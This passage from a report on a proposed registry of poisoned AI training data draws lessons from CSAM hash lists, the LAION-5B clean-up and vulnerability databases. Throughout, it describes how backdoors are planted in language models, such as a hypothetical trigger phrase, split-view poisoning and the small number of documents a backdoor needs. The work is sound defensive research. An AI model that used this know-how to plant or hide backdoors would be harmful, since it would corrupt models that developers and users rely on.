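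A list also has to be in a format that its members can use. Companies hash videos in several incompatible ways, and a database can't convert one kind of hash into another. *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) describes a project that the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, started with NCMEC, Meta and Google in 2022 to address this problem. Developers who wanted to compare hashes of poisoned text would have to agree early on how to clean up a page before hashing it, or their lists would be incompatible too.

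### What the law requires

Under US law, a company that becomes aware of suspected abuse material on its service must report it to NCMEC. The company does not have to look for such material, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) points out. Another provision allows NCMEC to give companies hashes of reported images, but companies do not have to use the hashes.

The Fourth Amendment is a reason to keep scanning voluntary, because it limits searches by the government but not searches that private companies choose to make. Techdirt reports that an appeals court ruled in Ackerman that NCMEC itself counts as a government agent. If Congress ordered companies to scan their customers' files, defendants could argue that the companies had become government agents too and ask courts to throw out the evidence.

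Voluntary scanning leaves large gaps. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to NCMEC, but only about 300 sent any in 2025, and five of those sent more than three-quarters of the total. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but companies that don't scan their files will rarely find abuse images even when they are there.

European privacy rules ban platforms from searching private messages for abuse images without a special exemption, and the temporary exemption expired on 3 April 2026. When the ban first took effect in December 2020, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% until lawmakers created the exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The lists were as good as before, but companies could no longer check messages against them.

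A poison registry would mostly avoid this obstacle, because developers would be searching their own training data, at least if that data did not include customers' private chats. But no law would require developers to report what they found, so a developer that found the teapot posts could delete them and tell nobody.

### AI-generated images

Even a carefully maintained list can't match an image that nobody has seen before. Offenders once had to photograph or film a child to make a new image, but now they can also generate one with AI. Generating images this way is the closest parallel to an attacker regenerating poisoned documents, because each new image starts out with no entry on the list.

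The number of AI-generated abuse images is growing quickly. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF identified 6,310 of them in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Reports to NCMEC connected to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure needs some care because 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon, which had been checking AI training data. About 182,000 of that year's reports concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

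Those 182,000 are less than 1% of all reports to NCMEC in 2025, which suggests that old files still make up most of the problem, although the true share of new images is probably higher. Hash matching is one of the main ways that platforms find abuse images, so new images are more likely to go unreported. A poison registry would produce the same bias. If members found most of their poison by matching it against the list, their reports would make it seem that attackers mainly reused old documents.

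In October 2023, NCMEC added an option to its report form for marking a file as AI-generated. Companies have hardly used it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that companies marked about 11,000 files from 2023 to 2025, while NCMEC's own analysts identified more than 158,000. Once analysts have labelled an image, NCMEC's systems recognise it automatically when it arrives again. A widely shared generated image can therefore end up on the list like any other.

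NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a service that lets people report real or AI-generated images of themselves in which they were under 18, and passes the hashes to participating platforms. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests, covering 273,000 images and videos. The person in the picture may know about it before any platform does, so the hash can sometimes reach the platforms before the picture has spread. Poisoned text seldom has a victim who could report it that early.

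To find images that no list contains, platforms use classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to judge what an image shows. Google introduced one for abuse images in 2018. Classifiers also make mistakes. In 2022 it became public that Google's software had flagged photos two fathers had taken of their children for medical reasons, and that Google had closed the fathers' accounts. A hash list would probably not have flagged the photos, because nobody had listed them before.

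Old images still matter even when offenders use AI. NCMEC's largest category of AI-related reports, apart from Amazon's, covers more than 145,000 cases in which someone used an AI tool on an existing abuse file, for instance to alter it. If the file is already on a list, the company that runs the tool can recognise it at upload, before the software produces anything new. Chatbot companies could do something similar with a poison registry by checking whether a user had pasted in a listed document and asked for 300 rewrites. That would only catch careless attackers, because others could download a model and run it on their own computer, where no company sees what they do, as Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) point out about image generators in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

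### Whether poisoned text is similar enough

Abuse image lists work mainly because offenders want particular pictures and keep sharing the same files. Someone who poisons training data cares only about what the model learns, so any few hundred posts that put pancakes after "lilac teapot" will work. Web archives and public datasets keep old poison in circulation, but the attacker has no reason to reuse it.

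The lists also depend on reviewers who can recognise the content on sight. Concentrix's nine moderators completed more than a million reviews in eight weeks while spending only 40 to 65% of their working time on reviewing. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about five seconds per review. Nobody could judge poisoned text at that speed. A reader of one teapot post would notice an odd recipe, but might take it for a joke or a mistake. An expert could need an hour to find a subtle error in code, and confirming its effect would still take a training run. Three reviews per entry would be expensive, but fewer would leave more mistakes in the registry.

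Finally, a federal statute defines what belongs on NCMEC's list. The auditors could check each file against it, and they disagreed with NCMEC about very few. No comparable statute defines poisoned training data, and the usual definition depends on what the developer intended. If a kettle company filled the web with articles written to make chatbots recommend its kettles, developers might disagree about whether that was poisoning or advertising. Members could agree to list only documents that plant a backdoor in a test model. That would settle most arguments but leave out material like Poison Fountain's faulty code, which has no trigger.

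Poison registries would have two advantages over abuse image lists. A false match would remove one web page from a developer's training data, whereas a false match to an abuse image can lead police to investigate an innocent person. Developers could therefore set a looser threshold and catch more edited copies, as long as they wrongly discarded far fewer than one page in a thousand. Poisoned text is also generally legal to possess, so members could exchange the documents themselves, test new fingerprints on them, and let outside researchers check the entries.

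## Hash lists applied to training data in the LAION-5B clean-up

In 2024, the German non-profit LAION searched a training dataset of 5.8 billion images for images of child abuse, using more than 16 million hashes from child protection organisations. A registry of poisoned data would work in much the same way.

Each entry in LAION-5B holds a link to an image rather than the image itself, along with a caption from the page and a few details such as a classifier's estimate of how explicit the image is. Anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the original websites. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) names Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen as image generators that trained on parts of LAION-5B. But a Google spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) said that only an unreleased research version of Imagen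 had used LAION data, and that the data came from a dataset older and smaller than LAION-5B.

### Links whose contents can change

Suppose one of the links leads to a photo of a wedding cake on a bakery's website. If the bakery closes and lets its domain expire, someone else can buy the domain and put a different picture at the same link. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

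Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) called this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired addresses to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, the older dataset. To test an attack with even fewer images, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel the targeted image 60% of the time. They looked for evidence of real attacks and found none.

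The researchers proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of every image so that download software could discard any file that had changed. LAION and the maintainers of two other datasets did this, and the researchers added the check to the most popular download tool. Published hashes help only if the download software checks them. Two older collections of face photos already had hashes, but nearly all the download scripts that other people had written did not check them.

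The check also discards many harmless images, because websites resize and recompress them. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A perceptual hash would keep more of the harmless images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

LAION computed its hashes in early 2023, months after it had finished collecting links, from whatever images the websites were serving by then. These could differ considerably from the originals. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M five months after its release, about 175 million of its 408 million images no longer closely resembled the originals. Any linked abuse image that was online in early 2023 was also hashed, so LAION could now compare its hashes with anyone's list of known abuse images.

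### Stanford's search

In August 2022, someone reported a LAION-5B entry whose caption suggested child abuse. According to 404 Media, a LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and the entry was gone. A tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, then led David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory to start searching the dataset thoroughly in September 2023.

US law doesn't let most researchers look at child sexual abuse images, even to confirm what they are. Thiel told Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that he sent links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched and checked the pictures so that Stanford didn't have to. The service accepted about five links per second by default, so checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years. Thiel therefore began with the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most explicit.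 Stanford examined more than 32 million entries, or about half a percent of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods:

1. PhotoDNA found copies of known images, including slightly edited ones. Analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) checked the matches.
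2. A nearest-neighbour search started from the confirmed images and looked for others with similar content. It used lists of numbers that a model had computed to describe each picture. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
3. A classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn scored candidates that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, and C3P looked at the highest-scoring ones.
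4. A comparison of exact hashes with a list from NCMEC found further known images.

The search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. Thiel considered even the larger figure an undercount. About 30% of the links that Stanford checked were dead, and anyone who had downloaded an image before its link died could still have it on disk. Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what the study had found.

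### What each list found

LAION learned of the Stanford study from the press on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published it, and withdrew the dataset that same day. It later complained that Stanford should have warned it first. Between February and April 2024, LAION compared its stored hashes with lists from C3P, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Thiel, so nobody at LAION had to open a link or see an image. The table shows the results LAION (2024) published.

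| Source of the list | Hashes | Matches in LAION-5B | Hashes per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 | 122,000 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 | 12,400 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 | 1.8 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION gives the total as 2,236 links and doesn't explain the difference. The likely reason is that many images were on both lists, since LAION mentions that the Stanford study drew on the same C3P information. If the total counts each link once, 625 of the matches were repeats.

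Despite that overlap, at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links, almost half, matched only Stanford's hashes, because IWF and C3P together can't have matched more than 1,147.

### Why 3,114 hashes found more than 16 million

Most of the files on the IWF and C3P lists had probably never been in LAION-5B. The lists also consisted of cryptographic hashes, which wouldn't match a copy that a website had recompressed. Stanford had searched LAION-5B directly, using methods that tolerate such changes, and could then list the exact hashes of the altered copies.

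One listed hash can also match several links. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. But at least 1,400 of Stanford's hashes matched nothing, perhaps because some websites changed their files between LAION's download and Stanford's search.

A poison registry could divide the work in the same way. Suppose one developer spends weeks reading complaints and training test models, finds the 300 teapot posts in a public text dataset, and publishes the exact hash of each post. Every other developer with that version of the dataset can then find all 300 in minutes, with practically no false matches. If the prankster rewords the posts, only later crawls are affected, because the developers already have copies of the originals.

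A registry works best when developers hold identical files. Text datasets often meet this condition better than LAION-5B does, because their publishers distribute the text itself instead of links. Hash matching is less useful for a developer's private crawl, where the same post may have different menus or spacing around it. Some entries could still carry over from one dataset to another. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* examines another large image dataset that overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both came from Common Crawl.

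Exact matching gives little information about poison that nobody has found. LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to abuse images known to IWF and C3P, and argues that most of those links are probably dead. But that bound would hold only if every known image appeared as an exact copy. Stanford's short list caught at least 1,089 links that 16 million hashes had missed, so others probably remain.

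### Hiding the deletions

Removing the links also risked exposing them, because old copies of LAION-5B were still in circulation and anyone could compare one with a cleaned version to see which links were gone. Thiel told Hendrix that the change log would amount to a published list of illegal images.

LAION solved this by removing far more entries than it needed to. It dropped about 65 million, or 1.1% of the dataset, that its classifier rated as very probably explicit and its keyword filters flagged as suspicious. Only about one in 29,000 of the removed entries had matched a hash. LAION released the cleaned dataset in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, along with a stricter version that left out about 176 million entries.

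People with an old copy of LAION-5B can clean it by deleting every entry that is missing from the new version. This lets thousands of people benefit from the confidential hash lists without seeing them or learning which entries were illegal.

Developers could clean a text dataset the same way, removing the teapot posts along with 100,000 other blog posts. An outsider comparing the versions would struggle to identify the poisoned posts or copy the technique. But the prankster who planted 300 posts knows which ones to look for, and if all 300 are missing from a dataset that kept 99% of its other blog posts, the prankster can tell that the campaign was discovered. To hide the discovery, the developers would have to leave some of the poisoned posts in.

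### Cheap deletions and expensive reports

LAION could delete 65 million entries because training data is replaceable, and it judged that the loss did not significantly affect the dataset's scale. When Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children, LAION could confirm the problem for only some of them, but it removed every entry that matched any of the links. An email provider could hardly delete customers' photos without confirming the problem first.

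Amazon's experience shows that a developer can tolerate many false matches. In 2025 it scanned billions of publicly available items before training its models, and flagged 1,098,047 as possible abuse material. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". In a letter to a US senator, Amazon (2026) reported that human reviewers had since confirmed only 4,376 of the items. The other 99.6% were false matches, but they hardly mattered for training, because even if Amazon had scanned only two billion items, it would have lost about 0.05% of them.

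Reporting all the matches to NCMEC caused problems. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how Amazon's 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 helped convince journalists and lawmakers that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. None of the reports concerned an AI-generated image. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the files nor their hashes, so its staff could do little with them. Amazon eventually retracted the 1,093,671 false reports.

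A poison registry should therefore keep the pages developers delete separate from the pages it lists. A developer can discard a page because it loosely resembles a listed one, but shouldn't submit that page as newly discovered poison. If developers submitted their loose matches, each false match would become an entry and produce more false matches for every other developer.

Mistaken deletions become harmful when they all affect one subject. Wrongly deleting a million pages scattered across the web would make no noticeable difference to a model, but a million pages could be almost everything written in a small language. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier warning that careless filters are likely to erase the experiences of marginalised groups. Before applying a registry entry, developers can check for this by sampling what it would remove.

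### Copies and trained models

LAION urged people who already had LAION-5B to delete or clean it, but no one could force them to. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts the actual data.

NudeNet, a smaller dataset of more than 700,000 images, is popular with researchers who build software to detect nudity. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The total is about one in a thousand images, compared with roughly one match in 2.6 million entries for LAION-5B. NudeNet had been available for download since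 June 2019, and C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Hash lists existed throughout those six years, but apparently nobody who distributed the dataset had checked it against them. The website distributing it removed the images after C3P sent a notice.

Cleaning a dataset also does not change models already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, and that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. Runway removed that model, or one much like it, from Hugging Face in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* describes it as an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion that had remained easily accessible for the eight months since the Stanford study. By then many people had copies. That November,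 Thorn reported in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024) that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular among offenders.

Even a late warning about poisoned text would give developers a reason to test their models. But companies that build on someone else's model would need the warning too, and many don't know what data went into that model. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) uses the example of a model trained with LAION-5B to argue for better records of which models and datasets each model derives from. With such records, developers could turn a registry entry about one dataset into a list of models to test.

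### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Deleting known abuse images doesn't stop an image generator from producing new ones, because the generator can combine things it learned separately. Some child safety organisations therefore recommend removing all pictures of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested how well this works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025). The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, so millions would remain in a dataset with billions of images.

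The researchers then trained models on filtered data and tested them with a harmless request for a picture of a child wearing glasses. The filtered models could still produce one, but needed a few more attempts than the unfiltered models. A little further training on pictures of children removed most of this difficulty, and worked even when the original filter had been perfect. Filtering also had side effects, such as making the models worse at drawing playgrounds.

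A backdoor should be easier to remove than a concept as common as childhood. A model can learn about children from many pictures, but only the planted posts connect "lilac teapot" with pancakes, so if the developer deletes all of those posts, the model can't learn the connection.

Deleting 94% of the prankster's 300 posts might also be enough. That would leave 18, far fewer than the 250 that can plant a backdoor, though the prankster could respond by publishing more.

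## Vulnerability databases, which record flaws instead of files

Vulnerability databases record the software flaws that malicious files exploit. The best known is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which has given flaws public identifiers since 1999. An entry names a product and the versions that have the flaw. An attacker who rewrites a malicious file changes its hash, but the entry stays valid because the flaw is still in the victim's software.

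### One flaw, from private report to patch

On 29 November 2025, the security researcher Lachlan Davidson privately told Meta about a flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let a stranger make a website's server run any program by sending it a specially written request.

Davidson and the developers then followed coordinated disclosure. In this practice, the person who finds a flaw and the people who maintain the software keep it secret so that attackers don't learn of it before a fix exists. This period of secrecy, called the embargo, lasted four days. On 3 December, the developers published the patch and the flaw's identifier, CVE-2025-55182, together. In *CVE-2025-55182*, Schaumann (2025) told a security mailing list that day which versions were affected, and Techzine reported which were fixed.

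| Field | CVE-2025-55182 |
|---|---|
| Description | An attacker can run code on the server without logging in |
| Affected software | Three React packages, in release 19.0.0, releases 19.1.0 and 19.1.1, and release 19.2.0 |
| Type of weakness | Unsafe handling of data received from outside |
| Severity | 10.0 out of 10 |
| Fixed versions | 19.0.1, 19.1.2 and 19.2.1 |

*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) reports that a working public exploit appeared about 30 hours after the announcement. On 5 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies a week to deal with it. GCVE, a European vulnerability database, also notes in its copy of the record that the flaw has been used in ransomware attacks. Attackers could write the malicious request in countless ways, but updating a server from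 version 19.1.1 to 19.1.2 stopped all of them from exploiting this flaw.

Poisoned data has no such fix, because it exploits a weakness of every language model, which is that it learns from whatever text it trains on. A record could still describe which data and models a campaign had reached. If the July version of a dataset contains the 300 teapot posts, that remains true after the prankster rewords them. The record would help everyone who uses the July version, but it would not stop the reworded posts from entering the next one.

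### Names, scores and packages

The CVE Program, which the non-profit MITRE operates with funding from CISA, gives each flaw an identifier. It lets hundreds of organisations, mostly software companies, assign identifiers within their own areas. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies CVE records and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. OSV, a database that Google started in 2021, collects records about open-source packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers download and build on. Its format lets a program look up a package by name and version.

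Even naming a flaw takes some coordination. Next.js, a website framework built on React, received a separate identifier for Davidson's flaw, but the CVE Program later rejected that identifier as a duplicate. Without that correction, a company could have counted one flaw as two. Two AI developers that found the teapot posts independently could likewise record them as two separate cases, especially if one had noticed the trigger and the other only the blogs.

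### Knowing what is inside

A company can't act on a vulnerability record for React if it doesn't know it uses React. Many site owners had never chosen the flawed packages, because the packages came inside Next.js, React Router and other frameworks.

The usual remedy is a software bill of materials, a list of every package and version inside a program. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) generates one for a small Python project and checks it against OSV. Attackers had compromised LiteLLM, a library for connecting software to language models, and the check correctly flags it.

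Such checks take seconds, but they only work if the names and version numbers are right. Douglas gives the compromised release of another package, Axios, as 1.14.1 in one place and 1.4.1 in a sample query, so anyone who copied the query would have checked the wrong release. The problem is bigger at larger companies. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers cause false matches that people have to sort out by hand.

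An equivalent inventory of training data would list every dataset and its version, the dates of every crawl, a fingerprint of each cleaned document, and the models trained on each collection. A developer that received the teapot warning could check within minutes whether it had the posts and which of its models were trained on them. Without an inventory, its engineers would have to search the original text, if the company had kept it.

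Companies that build on someone else's model can't search its training data. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers commit to their training data in a way that lets them later prove whether a particular item was in it, without revealing the rest.

A standard tool for this is a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. It publishes that hash before anyone asks about particular documents. To prove that a document was in the collection, it reveals the hashes that link the document to the published hash. For a billion documents, that takes only about 30 hashes. If the developer sorted the document hashes first, it can also prove that a document is missing by revealing the two neighbouring hashes that its hash would fall between.

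A customer could use this to ask whether a model's training data included any of the 300 listed posts, but the answer would cover only exact copies. The published hash also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that collection and nothing else. Cryptographers have designed proofs of training, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none that had been shown to work efficiently for large models. Getting developers to take part may also be difficult. Hugging Face already lets them sign the models they upload, which is much simpler, but fewer than 2% of its models use the feature.

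### A public registry of malicious packages

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) keeps a list of malicious packages, which is the nearest open equivalent to a poison registry. These packages are harmful on purpose, unlike the honest mistakes that most CVE records describe. For example, someone published a Python package called "reuests" to catch programmers who mistype "requests". As with poisoned web pages, the attacker puts harmful material in a public collection and waits for others to download it.

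The list launched in October 2023 with more than 15,000 reports. Its first sources were an OpenSSF project that analyses packages, the security firm Checkmarx, and GitHub, where many programmers store their code (Brown and Harush Kadouri, 2023). By May 2026 it held about 230,000 reports, according to *Supply-Chain Attacks Cluster* (Twinkle, 2026), an analysis by an AI agent on a security researcher's blog.

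That total exaggerates the number of separate attacks. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes a campaign that flooded npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, to earn cryptocurrency rewards. If all those packages are on the list, that one campaign accounts for about two-thirds of it. Far fewer appear in an ordinary month, such as April 2026, when AWS's scanner, Amazon Inspector, found 619 malicious packages (AWS, 2026). A poison registry could inflate its total in the same way by counting one prankster's teapot posts as 300 entries.

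OpenSSF (2024) accepts reports from anyone and takes automated feeds from organisations whose detections are usually right. Each report uses OSV's format and has an identifier starting with "MAL". One record can hold several organisations' reports of the same package. OSV's *MAL-2026-6582* (2026), for instance, combines reports from Amazon and GitHub and lists GitHub's identifier as an alias.

OSV withdrew *MAL-2026-4411* (2026), a mistaken report, about 16 hours after importing it. The record gives the package's name and version, Amazon Inspector's explanation, the time of the report, and several hashes, including a fuzzy hash of one file. The explanation is detailed and sounds convincing. According to it, the package impersonated a well-known graphics tool and drew users towards an attacker's other packages, although the package itself contained no code for stealing passwords or contacting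 the internet.

It was probably part of a much larger mistake. OSV withdrew 157 reports that day, 26 May 2026, because Amazon Inspector had flagged trusted packages as malware, including FastAPI, which many companies use to build web services. According to daily.dev, OSV had been accepting Amazon's reports since October 2025 without anyone validating them, and the false ones had already spread to other companies' security tools. In *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives Hit npm and PyPI*, Gooding adds that such errors could interrupt software releases and force maintainers to prove their projects were safe.

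When a report turns out to be false, OpenSSF moves it to a folder of withdrawn reports and adds the time of withdrawal, so that anyone who copied the report can also find the correction. If only some versions of a package are harmless, OpenSSF marks those versions and leaves the rest of the record in effect. A poison registry would need a similar process. Otherwise, a developer that had deleted a newspaper's articles because of a false entry would have no reason to restore them.

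GitHub takes further precautions when it copies OpenSSF's reports into its own database, which it uses to warn programmers. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes three:

- If an import contains far more reports than usual, the software stops, publishes none of them and alerts the staff.
- Every report keeps a link to the exact change in OpenSSF's list that it came from, which helps staff trace a bad report.
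- GitHub can undo a whole batch at once.

GitHub also discards reports that it wrote itself. More than half of the new npm reports each month were its own, coming back through OpenSSF's list. If GitHub had kept them, they could have looked like confirmation from a second organisation, much as antivirus companies' copied verdicts did in Kaspersky's experiment.

GitHub publishes malware reports without having a person read each one first, because a package that steals passwords can do a lot of damage during a review. Poisoned text is rarely as urgent, so a poison registry could usually have someone check each entry before publishing it.

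Programmers can also protect themselves by waiting. Douglas recommends installing only package releases that are at least three days old, since OSV has usually classified malicious ones by then. AI developers could also hold back newly crawled pages, but they might have to wait much longer. A malicious package can cause trouble as soon as someone installs it, whereas nobody may notice the teapot posts until a chatbot has learned from them.

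### Funding, backlogs and a flood of reports

In April 2025 the CVE Program nearly lost its funding. MITRE warned that its government contract would expire the next day, and CISA extended it at the last moment for 11 months. The program continued after the extension ended in March 2026, and by September CISA had moved on to improving the records. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the framework for this work. The near miss shows the danger of relying on one funder. If every member of a poison registry kept a full copy, at least the existing entries would survive if the registry closed.

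NIST, the standards agency that runs the NVD, has had a backlog of records awaiting analysis since early 2024. In 2025 it analysed nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year but still fewer than the 48,171 flaws added to the CVE list. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every record (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to records that meet certain criteria, such as those for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and has moved most of the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August the agency asked the public how to modernise the database.

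The number of recorded flaws has since grown faster than analysts expected. In April, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported a forecast of 70,135 for the year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Speakers at the CVE Program's July forum stressed that attackers use only a small share of published flaws, and that the number they use is growing much more slowly than the total.

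AI can produce reports faster than people can check them. On 5 November the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received a single email from Anthropic's scanning service reporting 45 vulnerabilities from a scan they had requested. The service rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Participants in the July forum said that report volumes had risen tenfold or more, and that even incorrect reports now often look professional.

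A poison registry could run into the same trouble if developers used language models to search their crawls for suspicious pages. The models might flag a million pages, each with a plausible explanation, and nobody could train test models on all of them. The registry would need to put the most important cases first, as CISA does with its list of exploited flaws. It could start with poison that had already changed the behaviour of a real model.

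### Whether poisoned data can get an identifier

A poisoned dataset would probably not receive a CVE identifier today, though a backdoored model might. The CVE Program requires a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and experts disagree about how to apply that definition to AI. When the program's AI working group asked its members which cases deserved an identifier, it got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had presented draft guidance to the program's board (CVE Board, 2025). The draft dealt with problems such as bugs in model-loading software, and the group stressed that most flaws arise in the applications built around a model. No final version seems to have appeared.

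NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for excluding most models. Attacks such as tricking a model with misleading input work on models in general, it says, so an identifier for one model would only repeat what everyone knows. It makes a possible exception for deliberately backdoored models, because the backdoor is in a particular file that users can identify and replace. NVIDIA publishes models and so has an interest in keeping them off the list, but it also makes the kind of software it thinks should be listed.

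The exception seems reasonable. If the teapot backdoor were in a model that people download, they could use an identifier to find out which version to replace. If the model ran only on the developer's servers, the developer could replace it for everyone, so customers would have less need for a record.

NVIDIA recommends supply-chain security tools instead of CVE records for poisoned datasets. OpenSSF's list is one such tool, and datasets would fit it fairly well, since a published dataset has a name and often a version, as a package does. But the list covers only the package sources that OSV supports, and in August 2026 OSV's homepage did not include Hugging Face among them. Adding Hugging Face would be a smaller change than redefining what counts as a vulnerability.

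Two existing resources are closer in subject but less useful for cleaning data. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI rather than particular datasets. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) classifies failures at different stages of a model's development, so it could probably hold a record of a poisoned dataset. But it is small, and far fewer security tools would pick up an AVID identifier than a CVE identifier.

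Proposals from 2026 address parts of the gap. Rootshell (2026) discusses a plan for an AI information sharing center and points out that poisoned data can keep corrupting later models for months after a developer has fixed the process that let it in. CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE Program, which has drawn up a pilot that lets researchers at leading AI companies assign identifiers. The pilot covers flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, so it wouldn't open the CVE list to poisoned data.

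### A record for a poisoning campaign

A record for the teapot campaign could borrow most of its structure from OpenSSF's reports. The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | POISON-2026-0017 | Gives the campaign one name, whoever finds it |
| Status | Confirmed | Changes to "withdrawn" if the report is wrong |
| Origin | Company A reported it on 3 March, and Company B repeated the test on 20 March | Separates independent checks from copied verdicts |
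| Planted behaviour | The model gives a pancake recipe | Shows testers what to look for |
| Trigger | "lilac teapot" | Lets members search their data and test their models |
| Sources | Four blogs, online from June to September 2025 | Identifies the crawls that could contain the posts |
| Documents | 300 exact hashes, plus fingerprints for near-duplicate matching | Finds the posts and lightly edited copies |
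| Affected datasets | The July and August versions of a public web dataset | Warns people who never crawled the blogs |
| Affected models | Two models trained on the July version | Tells their users to test or replace them |
| Evidence | A test model trained with the posts gave the recipe in 94 of 100 trials, and one trained without them never did | Lets members judge the claim |
| Known false matches | 45 pages by antique dealers and a children's author | Prevents members from deleting harmless pages |
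| Recommended action | Delete the posts before training, and test existing models | Tells members what to do |
| Sharing | Members only until 1 September | Sets the embargo |

Two of these fields would take considerable work to fill in. Someone may have to recover the trigger from a model that already has the backdoor, and someone has to train at least two models to provide the evidence.

The dates also need care. In November 2026, MITRE admitted that 87% of its recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). If a poison record gave the blogs a starting date that was a month too late, a developer might decide that its June crawl was clean and never search it.

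If the prankster reworded the posts, the exact hashes would no longer match, but members could still search for the trigger. If the prankster also changed the trigger and the blogs, both searches would fail, and someone would have to discover the campaign from scratch. The lists of affected datasets and models would remain correct in either case.

The embargo would be harder to manage than it was for React. React's developers had a patch ready in four days, but an AI developer might need months to retrain a model. Attackers also needed about 30 hours to produce a working public exploit for React, while anyone who read the teapot record could set off the backdoor by typing two words. The registry could therefore name the affected datasets and models first, and share the trigger and the documents only with its members until they had repaired their models.

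That wouldn't work for models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall every copy. Keeping the trigger secret would protect those users only until someone else discovered it, and in the meantime they couldn't test their copies. Security researchers face a similar choice when a software company never produces a patch, and many set a deadline and then publish anyway.

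## Matching poisoned documents that have been reworded

In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study of how many poisoned documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

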